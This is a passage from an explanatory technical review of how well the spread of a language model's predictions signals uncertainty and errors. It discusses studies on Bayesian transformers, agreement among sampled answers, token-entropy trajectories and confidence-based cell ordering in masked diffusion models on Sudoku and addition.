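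On sequences of the length it was trained on, a transformer's average error was 0.000075 bits. The error rose to 0.029 bits on sequences two and a half times as long, while an MLP's error was about 0.4 bits at both lengths. In a separate comparison of designs, the LSTM's error was also high, at 0.41 bits. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the mapping task only requires a record of which outputs have appeared, whereas the hidden state keeps changing, so the network must update all its probabilities at every step. In the same comparison, Mamba's error was 0.024 bits and the transformer's was 0.049. But that transformer's error was about 650 times as large as the first one's, although the two were almost the same size, so Mamba's lead may depend on how the researchers set up each network.

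These experiments show that a transformer can produce the right amount of spread. But the networks are tiny and each learned a single artificial task, so the result may not hold for a large language model answering ordinary questions.

### The same spread for different reasons

Even a perfect match doesn't show why a network is uncertain. One network might treat a coin as fair, while another treats it as either double-headed or double-tailed, with equal chances. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip. Seeing the result would make the second network certain of every later flip, but it wouldn't change the first network's predictions.

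In the preprint *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) use a method that can tell such cases apart. They have the network extend a sequence many times and calculate the share of heads in each long continuation. Every share would be close to half for the first network, and either zero or one for the second. They tried this on a transformer trained on flips of coins whose bias was equally likely to take any value. After a prompt of 32 flips with five heads, the distribution of shares closely matched the exact posterior, which has a mean of about 0.18. The method suits networks trained on this special kind of sequence, and the researchers have not applied it to ordinary language models.

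### When the expected structure is hidden or absent

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on sequences with richer structure. One type resembles a piece moving at random on an eight-by-eight board, where each token represents a square. The piece's row and column change independently, so a predictor that uses this structure has to learn only two small tables of probabilities instead of one table for all 64 squares. The researchers measured each network's extra loss relative to a predictor given the exact probabilities. They calculated the same quantity for an ideal predictor given the type of sequence but not the probabilities that generated the particular sequence.

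In the hidden version, the board has two rows and eight columns, and the 16 labels are assigned to squares at random for each new sequence. The network has to work out from the sequence which labels belong together. After 1,024 tokens, two transformers with two layers had extra losses of 0.143 and 0.134 bits, no better than the 0.124 bits of a predictor that ignores the rows and columns. Transformers with eight layers reached 0.040 bits, close to the ideal predictor's 0.038. They also had more training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra layers.

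To remove the structure, Feder and Urbanke took networks trained on the fixed eight-by-eight board and shuffled the labels of the squares. Rows and columns, as the network had learned to read them, no longer moved independently. In one test, the transformer still had an extra loss of 2.31 bits after 1,024 tokens. The ideal predictor, held to the same mistaken assumption, had 2.30 bits. More tokens would hardly help, because its extra loss approaches a limit of about 2.24 bits:

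$$\text{limit} = H(r_{\text{next}} \mid r) + H(c_{\text{next}} \mid c) - H(s_{\text{next}} \mid s)$$

Here *r*, *c* and *s* are the current row, column and square. The first two terms add up to the average entropy of the best forecast that treats row and column separately. The last term is the true entropy of the next square. So at the limit, the ideal predictor's forecast is too diffuse by exactly the information it misses. An excess of 2.24 bits corresponds to about 4.7 times as many equally likely options. This equality is certain only for the ideal predictor, because the experiment measured loss, not entropy. But the transformer's loss was almost the same as the ideal predictor's.

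Feder and Urbanke also tested the transformers' predictions after a token's first appearance, when the network has not yet seen what tends to follow it. In sequences where the other tokens give no clue, the transformers spread their probability almost evenly, as they should. In sequences where certain successors are more likely after every token, the transformers used what had followed other tokens. In one test, this lowered the loss by 0.79 bits compared with an even spread. The networks had at most 26 million parameters. Feder and Urbanke also note that matching the ideal predictor's loss doesn't prove that a network performs the same calculation internally.

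### Many correct programs

Researchers have no exact posterior to compare with a real language model's distribution, so they usually check whether the spread is greater when the answer is wrong. In an early attempt, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic drew 200 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and estimated the entropy from the probabilities of the complete texts. They expected a model to give much the same answer on every run if it knew the answer, and to invent a variety of answers if it didn't.

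Kadavath and colleagues found that entropy partly predicted whether a model's answer was correct. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, had lower average entropy on the questions it answered correctly. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, the model's programs passed more often when entropy was low. But as models got larger, entropy became worse at separating the programming problems they could solve from those they couldn't. The larger models solved harder problems, often with many different correct programs. The researchers concluded that entropy was "not a robust measure" of whether a model knows an answer, especially for larger models.

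This result is stronger evidence against measuring entropy over exact texts than against measuring spread in general. Two programs that differ only in a variable name count as different texts, and a long program has more room for such variation than a one-word trivia answer. Grouping programs by what they return on the same inputs would put most correct solutions to a problem in one group, much as semantic entropy groups sentences by meaning. Wrong programs with different faults would mostly fall into different groups. If a problem allows several correct outputs, however, this grouping would still leave some spread among correct programs.

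### Too little spread

The opposite failure is a sharp distribution when the information doesn't settle the answer. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) compiled 210 everyday inferences whose conclusions are possible but not certain. They took 105 items from an older test of common sense, each with a situation and two possible effects, and turned each effect into a separate inference. In one, the situation is an accident on the highway and the conclusion is that traffic was worse than usual. Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each conclusion was from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, each rated it 30 times.

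The models' scores mostly matched people's ratings on inferences that people found very likely or very unlikely. On the inferences in between, people's ratings were spread out, but the models rarely gave scores near the middle. Gemini 3's scores varied less than people's on every one of the 210 inferences. A new group of people who rated 30 of the inferences produced similar distributions, so the human variation was not just noise. Raising the temperature did not make the models' scores vary as much as people's, and models often produced endless random tokens before reaching that level. Giving the model a different persona on each run had little effect. Pooling the scores of all eight models helped, but did not fully reproduce the variation in people's ratings.

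Claude Opus 4.6 varied even less, typically giving the same score on all 30 runs. Kamath and colleagues left it out of the main analysis because it almost never produced reasoning before answering, possibly because the system had classified the questions as too easy to need it.

The human spread is between different people, while the model's is between repeated runs of one system, so the two are not quite comparable. One person asked 30 times might also give nearly the same score each time. A model that answered 50 on every run would show no variation, yet its answer would express a lot of uncertainty. The shortage of middle scores is therefore better evidence of overconfidence than the lack of variation. These inferences also have no correct probabilities, so the study shows that models differ from people but doesn't prove that the models are wrong.

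### Valid predictions from an incoherent map

A model without excess spread may still have missed the structure of the task. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* by training transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two intersections. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' predictions, it looked little like Manhattan, with impossible street orientations and flyovers over other streets. The models' route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

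Checking one turn at a time misses such problems because different places often allow the same next move. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, yet on a board with 1,000 rows its next move is valid in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. If the players choose at random among the open columns, a predictor that tracks the board perfectly would also give each column 1/7 until one fills up. Until then, both predictors make only valid moves and have a spread of 2.81 bits, so neither measure can distinguish them.

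Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. A model should allow exactly the same onward journeys after any two routes to the same intersection, and at least one different journey if the routes end at different intersections, though the difference may only appear after several turns. They also prove that a model has recovered all the rules if its valid next tokens are exactly right after every possible sequence. This guarantee doesn't cover a model that is right 99% of the time, because the remaining 1% may include all the cases that distinguish one state from another. The taxi results concern validity, not entropy, but a model that put nearly all its probability on one valid turn would pass the one-step check just as easily.

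*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in physics. The researchers trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it accurately predicted orbits in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Its predictions were poor, and the formula that fitted them best looked nothing like Newton's law of gravity. The formula also changed depending on which part of the data the researchers used, which suggests that the network had learned separate shortcuts instead of one law.

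## How well does spread separate right from wrong answers on benchmarks?

Benchmarks have answer keys, so researchers can check whether a model's spread is larger on the questions it gets wrong. It usually is for the answer distribution. The answer-token distribution is a much less reliable guide, and studies of how entropy changes along a reasoning trace partly contradict each other. Most of these tests use numbers or option letters as answers, which avoids the problem Kadavath and colleagues had with computer programs.

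### Disagreement between repeated runs

In *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?*, Yeom, Park and colleagues (2026) used four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to generate 40 reasoning traces for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems sorted by difficulty. The models gave more distinct answers on problems they got wrong, but also on harder problems, so the two effects are hard to separate. The number of distinct answers is also a crude measure of spread, because a 39–1 split and a 20–20 split both count as two, although their entropies are 0.17 bits and 1 bit.

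Arana, Carandang and colleagues ran a smaller test on commercial models in *When Models Hesitate* (2026), a paper for a student workshop at the computational linguistics conference ACL. They gave 130 tasks to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, sampled five responses per task from each model, and took the majority answer. All five answers agreed in 421 of the 520 task-model pairs, and the shared answer was wrong in 9.5% of them. In the other 99 pairs, the majority answer was wrong 61.6% of the time.

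The accuracies that Arana and colleagues report at different entropy thresholds imply that about 54% of majority answers were wrong when one of the five answers dissented, and about 80% when more than one did. The AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.80 for three of the models. It was only 0.64 for GPT-4o, but that estimate is imprecise because the model made just 14 errors (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.77).

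These figures overstate how well the method works, because 30 of the tasks require the model to follow a rule, such as writing a sentence without digits. The researchers checked each of these responses with a program and treated "pass" or "fail" as the answer. Someone who can run this check already knows which responses are wrong and doesn't need entropy. The AUROC was 0.963 on the rule-following tasks, but only 0.680 on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 0.656 on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. An AUROC of 0.963 is possible only if at least 28 of the 30 errors on the rule-following tasks had split verdicts, so these tasks supplied nearly half of the 61 errors in the group with disagreement. The method also missed 40 of the 101 errors because the answers were unanimous.

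### Sampled answers compared with answer tokens

Althoubi (2026), in the preprint *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured both distributions on the same responses from eight open-weight models. Four of the eight are Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each counted twice, once with reasoning switched on and once with it off. The other four are two Olmo-3-Think models, which always reason before answering, and two Gemma-3 models, which are not trained to reason this way. Comparing the same weights with reasoning on and off is useful because reasoning models usually also differ from other models in size, training data and post-training.

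Each model answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times at a temperature of 0.6, giving 74,944 responses across all models. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain competition mathematics questions with open-ended answers. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, and MMLU-Pro has exam questions with ten.

Althoubi reports macro AUROCs, which are averages of the separate AUROCs for the five benchmarks. For entropy over the eight sampled answers, these were between 0.828 and 0.879 for all eight models, and the lowest result for any model on a single benchmark was 0.599. For answer-token entropy, the macro AUROCs were only 0.453 to 0.621, and results varied widely between benchmarks. Olmo-3-Think-32B scored 0.803 on AIME, where low entropy was a fairly good sign that an answer was right, but only 0.389 on MATH-500. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended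 to have lower entropy than right ones, so low entropy on MATH-500 was a slight sign that this model's answer was wrong.

The difference between the two measures fits the earlier example, in which traces split between 12 and 18 but a single run showed no sign of the disagreement. Repeated runs take more compute, though, because the model must generate eight full responses.

Agreement was slightly less informative with reasoning switched on. On MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.956 to 0.939 for Qwen3-32B. On the other four benchmarks combined, it fell by about 0.06 for both models. This may be because reasoning made the models' wrong answers coincide more often. However, agreement was more informative without reasoning on only three of the five benchmarks.

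### When a more probable answer is more likely to be wrong

Althoubi also fitted a formula for each model that predicts whether an answer is right from a weighted sum of six signals. These were agreement, response length, answer-token entropy, the log probability of the answer tokens, the number of hedging words such as "maybe", and the score of a probe (a small classifier attached to the model). The weight on the answer's log probability was negative for every model that reasoned:

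| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.176 | +0.129 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.379 | −0.080 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | −0.101 | – |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | −0.249 | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | – | +0.298 |
| Gemma-3-27B | – | +0.211 |

A negative weight means that if two answers have the same values on the other five signals, the formula gives the more probable one a lower chance of being correct. For Qwen3-8B, turning on reasoning reversed the weight's sign, although the network's parameters stayed the same. For Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both settings, so Althoubi claims a reversal only for the smaller model.

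The proposed explanation is that a reasoning trace commits the model to an answer before it writes the answer tokens. The probability of those tokens then mostly reflects how strongly the trace indicates a result, whereas without a trace it reflects how strongly the question alone indicates the answer. A trace that repeats a wrong result several times could make the answer tokens more probable than a trace that reaches the right result in its last line.

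The evidence for this is weak because Althoubi fitted the formula once per model and gives no confidence intervals. The weights also depend on which other signals are in the formula. If log probability and agreement tend to rise together, the fitted formula can give agreement a large positive weight and log probability a negative one, even if high log probability on its own would predict correct answers. According to the abstract, answer log probability predicts errors when reasoning is on, but the weights show this only when the other five signals are held fixed.

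Agreement had the largest weight in every model, and the other signals added little. When Althoubi included MATH-500, the benchmark used for fitting, the six-signal formula's AUROC was an average of 0.012 higher than agreement's. On the four other benchmarks, the average difference was −0.0003.

### Does entropy fall steadily when the reasoning is right?

A method that takes less compute tracks the model's uncertainty through a single reasoning trace. In the preprint *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write one solution to each of 300 GSM8K problems. After each step, the model completed the solution five times from that point, and Zhao calculated the entropy of the five final answers. Zhao counted a trace as monotone if this entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

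Monotone traces ended in the right answer 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the others. The total fall in entropy did not predict correctness (correlation −0.06). Zhao concludes that the shape of the entropy curve matters more than the size of the drop, and suggests that some wrong traces lose entropy quickly because they converge on a wrong answer.

A simpler explanation may be that the test for monotone traces allows entropy to stay the same between steps, although Zhao describes these traces as losing entropy at every step. If all five completions agree at every step, the entropy is zero throughout and the trace passes. Problems like this are probably easy, so they would raise the monotone group's accuracy while keeping its average fall small. The total fall was slightly smaller for correct traces (0.59 nats) than for incorrect ones (0.68).

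The pattern held up in larger tests. The table shows accuracy by the number of steps at which entropy rose, with the number of problems in brackets:

| Rises in entropy | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% (898) | 63.7% (135) |
| One | 86.4% (302) | 43.4% (173) |
| Two | 72.3% (83) | 24.2% (120) |
| Three or more | 63.9% (36) | 9.7% (72) |

These counts give an AUROC of about 0.65 on GSM8K and 0.72 on MATH-500. The yes-or-no test in the first experiment had an AUROC of only 0.59, because most of the wrong answers also came from monotone traces. This was despite the two groups differing in accuracy by 22 percentage points. The gap was larger for another model, Mistral-7B, at 35 points on 300 GSM8K problems.

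The first experiment deserves less weight than the full run. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 63% of the problems in it but about 90% of the complete benchmark. That difference is far too large for chance in a random sample of 300, so some part of the setup must have changed. With three other random seeds, the accuracy gap between monotone and other traces was 5 to 14 points. Agreement among full solutions also predicted correctness at least as well as the shape of the curve did. When Zhao kept the 221 problems with the highest agreement among three full solutions, 70.6% of the answers were right, compared with 68.8% for the 221 monotone traces.

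### Spikes and drops in token entropy

Other studies use the entropy of each next-token distribution along the trace, which requires no extra sampling. This entropy includes uncertainty about wording as well as about the answer.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*, a preprint, found 1.7 to 3.6 times as many entropy spikes in wrong solutions as in right ones by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. They combined two counts into a score, the Entropy Dynamics Instability Score. One counts the positions where entropy is well above its value a fixed number of tokens earlier. The other counts the tokens whose entropy is well above the lowest value so far. With $S_{\text{burst}}$ and $S_{\text{rebound}}$ for the two counts and $H$ for the sequence of token entropies, the score is

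$$\text{EDIS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(S_{\text{burst}} + S_{\text{rebound}})\,(1 + \text{Var}(H))$$

Zhu and colleagues describe the second count as a sign of false confidence followed by new doubt. But most tokens in a trace have very low entropy, so the lowest value so far will usually be close to zero after the first few words. From then on, the count includes every token whose entropy is above the threshold, whether or not the model was confident beforehand.

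Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, report what looks like the opposite. In reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3, they found that correct traces have more frequent and larger drops in token entropy. Entropy has to rise before it can drop again, though. For any sequence of token entropies,

$$\text{sum of drops} - \text{sum of rises} = H_{\text{first}} - H_{\text{last}}$$

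If the entropies are 0.1, 1.5, 0.2, 1.2 and 0.1, for example, the drops and the rises both add up to 2.4. The two totals differ only by the difference between the first and last values, which is negligible over thousands of tokens. Correct traces with larger total drops must therefore also have larger total rises, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that rises indicate wrong solutions.

The data may conflict less than the descriptions suggest. Jiang and colleagues' curves are smoothed averages from AIME problems, and they show entropy declining over the course of correct traces and staying high in wrong ones. Entropy can decline this way without many sharp drops between neighbouring tokens. The pattern is also compatible with wrong solutions having more spikes, and with the smooth decline that Gwak and colleagues saw in correct traces. The models also differ, because those Jiang and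 colleagues studied have a long separate thinking phase and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B does not.

### Is even reasoning better reasoning?

Gwak and colleagues based their study on the uniform information density hypothesis from psycholinguistics, which holds that people communicate efficiently by spreading information evenly over an utterance. Applied to reasoning traces, it suggests that sudden jumps in entropy are a sign of flawed reasoning. *Revisiting the UID Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) instead found that correct traces were less uniform over their whole length, and that uniformity from one step to the next had mixed effects.

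Both results can be true of the same traces. Suppose the entropy of five steps is 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 bits in one trace, and 0.7, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 in another. Both average 0.6 bits. The declining trace never jumps upwards, but its variance is ten times as large, at 0.08 compared with 0.008. It is therefore uniform when measured by jumps but non-uniform when measured by variance.

*The Density of Thought* (Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the direction depends on training, but its numbers do not support this. The study measured how much the average surprise of a token varied between steps on 60 GSM8K problems. It reports that correct solutions were more even than wrong ones in models with ordinary instruction training, and less even in models distilled from a reasoning model. The paper defines the gap as the variance of correct solutions minus that of wrong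 ones. The gap is +0.020 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, an instruction-trained model, and +0.013 and +0.014 for the distilled models. By this definition, correct solutions were less even in all three, and the reported reversal appears only because the paper interprets the Qwen2.5-1.5B gap the wrong way round. Another table gives that gap as +0.002. With 60 problems per model, differences this small may well be noise.

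### Measuring difficulty by accident

A measure can have a high AUROC on a benchmark without detecting anything about a particular piece of reasoning. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each, and gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. Every response to the easy question has an average token entropy of 0.2 bits, and every response to the hard one has 0.6. Using low entropy to predict correctness gives an AUROC of 0.90 across all twenty responses, even though entropy can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

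Pool the 20 responses and there are ten right answers and ten wrong ones, which make 100 pairs. The right answer has lower entropy in 81 pairs, the two are tied in 18, and the right answer has higher entropy in one. The AUROC is

$$0.81 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.18 = 0.90$$

Within each question, however, all ten responses have the same entropy, so the AUROC is 0.5. The measure identifies the hard question but not the wrong responses to it.

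The entropy of the answer distribution has only one value per question, so it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. A user can still use it to choose which questions to check by hand. But comparisons across questions can't by themselves show that spikes or drops in a trace reveal faulty reasoning, because a model may produce more of them on hard questions whether its solution is right or wrong. Testing that claim requires comparing right and wrong solutions to the same question.

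Much of the spread seems to come from the question. Yeom and colleagues trained a probe to predict the entropy of the sampled answers from the model's internal representation of the question, before the model wrote anything. The predicted entropy rose with the difficulty level in MATH-500 and was higher still for AMC and AIME problems. Jiang and colleagues' smoothed curves pool responses from all the AIME problems, so the curve for correct answers probably draws more heavily on easy problems than the curve for wrong answers does.

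In the first experiment, Zhao tried to control for difficulty by using agreement among three complete solutions as a proxy. Among problems with the same level of agreement, monotone traces were still 18 to 24 points more accurate. With agreement, trace length and question length held fixed, their odds of being right were 2.4 times as high (95% interval 1.4 to 4.0). This is useful evidence that the signal reflects more than difficulty, but three solutions can only sort problems into three broad groups, and the control comes from the run with the unexplained low accuracy.

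Another of Zhao's results could be due to difficulty alone. The calibration error of a confidence score based on token probabilities rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth, while the score itself stayed close to 0.81. At that level of confidence, the two errors correspond to accuracies of about 62% and 50%. The model may become more overconfident as it reasons, but only long solutions have an eighth step, and these tend to belong to hard problems, so the error could rise even if the model's overconfidence didn't change within any one solution.

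Combining benchmarks can cause the same problem. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B was right on 19% of AIME responses and 76% of MMLU-Pro responses. With reasoning, it was right on 72% and 83%. Agreement can pick up the gap in accuracy between benchmarks, which is much smaller with reasoning. Some of the fall in agreement's AUROC on Althoubi's four combined benchmarks might therefore come from this narrower gap. The smaller fall on MATH-500 can't come from mixing benchmarks.

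### Longer responses are more often wrong

Response length alone is a strong signal of correctness. When Althoubi ranked responses from shortest to longest, the AUROC on open-ended mathematics was between 0.757 and 0.965. Hard problems need longer solutions, and models also write more when they have trouble solving a problem. Agreement still did better than length on MATH-500 for both Qwen3 models, with and without reasoning. Gwak and colleagues note, however, that wrong traces can also be concise and have few steps.

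Any measure that accumulates over a response will tend to track the response's length. The number of hedging words had an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance, after Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict.

The same concern applies to spike counts, because the formula used by Zhu and colleagues does not divide by the number of tokens. A response three times as long with the same rate of spikes gets about three times the score. When they weighted votes between candidate answers, their measure led to more correct choices than mean token entropy. But mean entropy does divide by length, so the advantage could come from the spikes or from the length. Althoubi also cites a study by Devic and colleagues in which response length correlated above 0.8 with the number of tokens of the 50 highest-entropy kinds.

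Jiang and colleagues divide their total of entropy drops by the logarithm of the response's length, but this removes little of the effect of length. If a response doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens at the same rate of drops, the total also doubles, while the logarithm grows by only 10%. A longer response therefore scores as better at resolving uncertainty on this measure and as more unstable on the other.

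### Answer format and grading

Two wrong answers to a multiple-choice question match by chance much more often than two wrong numerical answers. Eight random guesses among four options have an average agreement of 44%, while eight random guesses among a thousand numbers will usually all be different. Models can also pick an option because of its position in the list. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, so some of the original agreement depended on the order of the options.

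Lucky guesses limit how well any signal can do. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction *K* of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. With accuracy *a* and a chance *c* of guessing correctly,

$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}, \qquad \text{highest AUROC} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{K}{a}\right)$$

Here *K/a* is the share of right answers that the model knew. A perfect signal would rank all of these above the wrong answers, but it couldn't distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so the remaining right answers would outrank wrong ones only half the time. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of the GPQA-Diamond responses that the grader could read. With four options, *K* is 0.18, so 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses and the highest possible AUROC is 0.735. Its AUROC for agreement was 0.605, which is less poor when compared with this limit than with 1.

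All 16 multiple-choice results in the study were below the limit. But the formula assumes that a model does at least as well as random guessing on every question. If trick questions led the model to the same wrong option almost every time, a signal that detected those questions could exceed the limit.

Response length also predicted correctness less well on the two multiple-choice benchmarks, where lengths vary less, with an AUROC of only 0.521 to 0.798. According to Althoubi, this could explain why Devic and colleagues found length to be a weaker signal. They had attributed its usefulness to post-training for reasoning, but length's highest AUROC on MATH-500, 0.929, came from Gemma-3-27B, which has had no such training.

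Grading mistakes can make a measure seem to predict errors when it doesn't. If a grader tends to mark long correct answers as wrong, length will seem to predict errors. Althoubi reduced this risk by requiring an exact match with a number or option letter, but exact matching causes other problems. On GPQA-Diamond, 7% of Gemma-3-12B's responses gave something other than one of the four letters, often a calculated value. Before Althoubi excluded such responses from the measures of spread, one model appeared to have 20 answer options on a four-option test. The grader also marked these responses as wrong, so including them would have increased spread and errors together. Responses cut off at the 32,768-token limit can similarly link length to errors. On AIME, 11% of Olmo-3-Think-7B's responses were cut off, and most of those contained no answer, so some of the longest responses were marked wrong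 only because they reached the limit.

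## What happens on Sudoku and ARC puzzles?

In Sudoku, a solver fills a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Sharpness can be tested differently here than on the mathematics benchmarks, because some models produce a separate distribution for every blank cell. If sharp predictions are usually right, a model that fills those cells first should solve more puzzles.

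A Sudoku puzzle has only one solution, so the clues leave no uncertainty about any blank cell. If the model spreads its confidence over several digits in a cell, it hasn't worked out the value.

### Filling a grid in any order

An ordinary language model writes a grid from the first cell to the last, whereas a masked diffusion model can fill the cells in any order. During training, it learns to predict a random set of hidden tokens in each example from the visible ones. To solve a Sudoku, the model computes a distribution over digits for every blank cell, fills one or more of those cells, and recomputes the distributions for the rest. In the standard procedure, the model never changes a digit it has written.

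Take the row 4 _ 7 9 1 _ 3 _ 8, which still needs 2, 5 and 6. Suppose the second cell's column already contains a 2 and a 5, the eighth cell's column contains a 2, and nothing else restricts the three blanks. A model that applies only these direct restrictions would have the following distributions:

| Blank | Possible digits | Top probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second cell | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 bits |
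| Sixth cell | 2, 5, 6 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.58 bits |
| Eighth cell | 5, 6 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 bit |

Writing 6 in the second cell leaves only 5 for the eighth, and then only 2 for the sixth. A model that started with the sixth cell would have to guess among three digits and be wrong two times out of three.

Choosing the cell with the highest top probability, the largest margin or the lowest entropy gives the same first move here. These rules can disagree when no cell's digit is certain, because a cell with its probability split almost evenly between two digits has fairly low entropy but a small margin.

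In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested a masked diffusion model on Sudoku. It solved fewer than 7% of puzzles when it filled cells in random order, but the same network solved almost 90% when it chose cells by margin. When choosing by margin, it also outperformed left-to-right models that had seven times as many parameters and had been trained with the right order for filling the cells.

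Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to avoiding hard predictions. A left-to-right model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, but a masked model has to learn predictions for every possible set of hidden tokens, and some of these are much harder than others. For example, checking whether values satisfy some constraints is easy, but recovering the values from the constraints can be very hard. Assuming a conjecture from statistical physics, they prove that for some simple kinds of data no fast algorithm can make many of these predictions. The cells where a model spreads its probability over several values may therefore be the ones it can't yet predict well, and filling other cells first can make them easier.

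### Which cell should come first?

Later comparisons disagree about which measure of sharpness works best. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Thoughts*, tested several orders on a model with a billion parameters that filled one cell at a time. Mohamud, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion*, a preprint, used a model with 6 million parameters and added random noise to the scores that determined the order. Both also trained a small extra network to choose the next cell while leaving the main model unchanged. The table shows the accuracy in each study:

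| Order | Xu and colleagues | Mohamud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.7% | 7.3% |
| Highest top probability | 82.0% | 18.7% |
| Largest margin | 80.0% | 91.5% |
| Lowest entropy | 81.0% | 25.5% |
| Human solving order | 76.6% | – |
| Learned order | 91.8% | 93.8% |

The noise explains most of the disagreement. When Mohamud and colleagues removed it, choosing by top probability did better than choosing by margin. Noise may hurt top probability more because margin puts a wider gap between clear and doubtful cells. In the example row, the second cell leads the eighth by 0.5 in top probability but by 1 in margin, so the same amount of noise is more likely to reverse their order in top probability. The large advantage for margin therefore comes mainly from noisy selection, and is little evidence of which measure better identifies a correct digit.

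In Xu and colleagues' experiment, choosing which cell to fill next by top probability rather than at random led to fewer failed puzzles and fewer mistakes in each failed puzzle. With the top-probability order, 98.56% of cells were right and 18% of puzzles failed, so the average failed puzzle had about 8% of its cells wrong, compared with about 27% for random order. We would expect this difference if early mistakes lead to later ones.

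The human order follows the logic of the puzzle, but it did worse than any of the three sharpness rules, perhaps because the model had too little training on it. After Xu and colleagues trained the model further on grids filled in the human order, its accuracy rose from 76.6% to 97.8%. The same kind of training with the learned order raised accuracy from 91.8% to 97.5%. The best order therefore depends on which predictions the model has learned to make well.

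They also report that the learned order is closer to the human order than the orders produced by the sharpness rules are, but the numbers can't all be right. The average agreement score is 0.735, where 1 is perfect agreement, yet only 59% of puzzles score above zero. Even if all of those puzzles scored 1, the average could be no higher than 0.59.

Mohamud and colleagues also tested an "oracle" rule, which uses the solution to pick the cell where the model gives the correct digit the highest probability. With this rule, the model solved every puzzle. It therefore had at least one cell it could fill correctly at each step, and the failures under the other rules came from choosing the wrong cell. No real system could match the oracle, because skipping the cells where the model is confidently wrong requires the solution.

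### The confidence shortcut

A model can be confident about a token because the visible context determines it, or because the token fits a pattern that usually holds. *The Confidence Shortcut*, a preprint by Kim and No (2026), studies this difference using addition, where the right order is known. In 5136 + 1867 = 7003, the units add up to 13, which carries a 1. The tens and the hundreds each add up to nine, so they pass the carry along, and the first digit of the answer is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. A model that looks only at the leftmost column or two would miss the carry and write 6.

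In random additions, a column adds up to nine only one time in ten, so a rule based on the three columns to the right finds the carry in 999 cases out of 1,000. A model that learned this shortcut could be very confident and almost always right on ordinary additions, but its confidence would be unjustified on those with a long chain of nines. The digits within such a chain and the first digit after it all depend on the same carry, so a model that can't trace the carry should be unsure about all of them.

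Kim and No trained small models on 20,000 additions of 32-digit numbers. They compared choosing the token with the highest top probability to working from the units upwards, as people do on paper. They also tested two training methods designed to suit confidence-based filling. PUMA trains the model on the partly filled answers that this order produces, with the correct digits in place. PAPL gives more weight to hidden tokens whose correct value the model already considers likely. The table shows the share of sums that each model got completely right:

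| Training | Ordinary sums, most confident first | Chains of 28 or more, most confident first | Chains of 28 or more, units first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random masking | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| PUMA | 99.9% | 90.8% | 100% |
| PAPL | 99.9% | 2.6% | 3.0% |

With standard training, confidence-based filling did little harm. PUMA increased the harm, although the model could still solve every sum when the digits were filled in the right order. PAPL damaged the predictions themselves, so changing the order barely helped. In 751 of 2,281 test cases with carry chains, the PUMA model wrote the digit after the chain before any digit within it. Each time, it based the carry on the local column, and it was right in 441 cases and wrong in 310.

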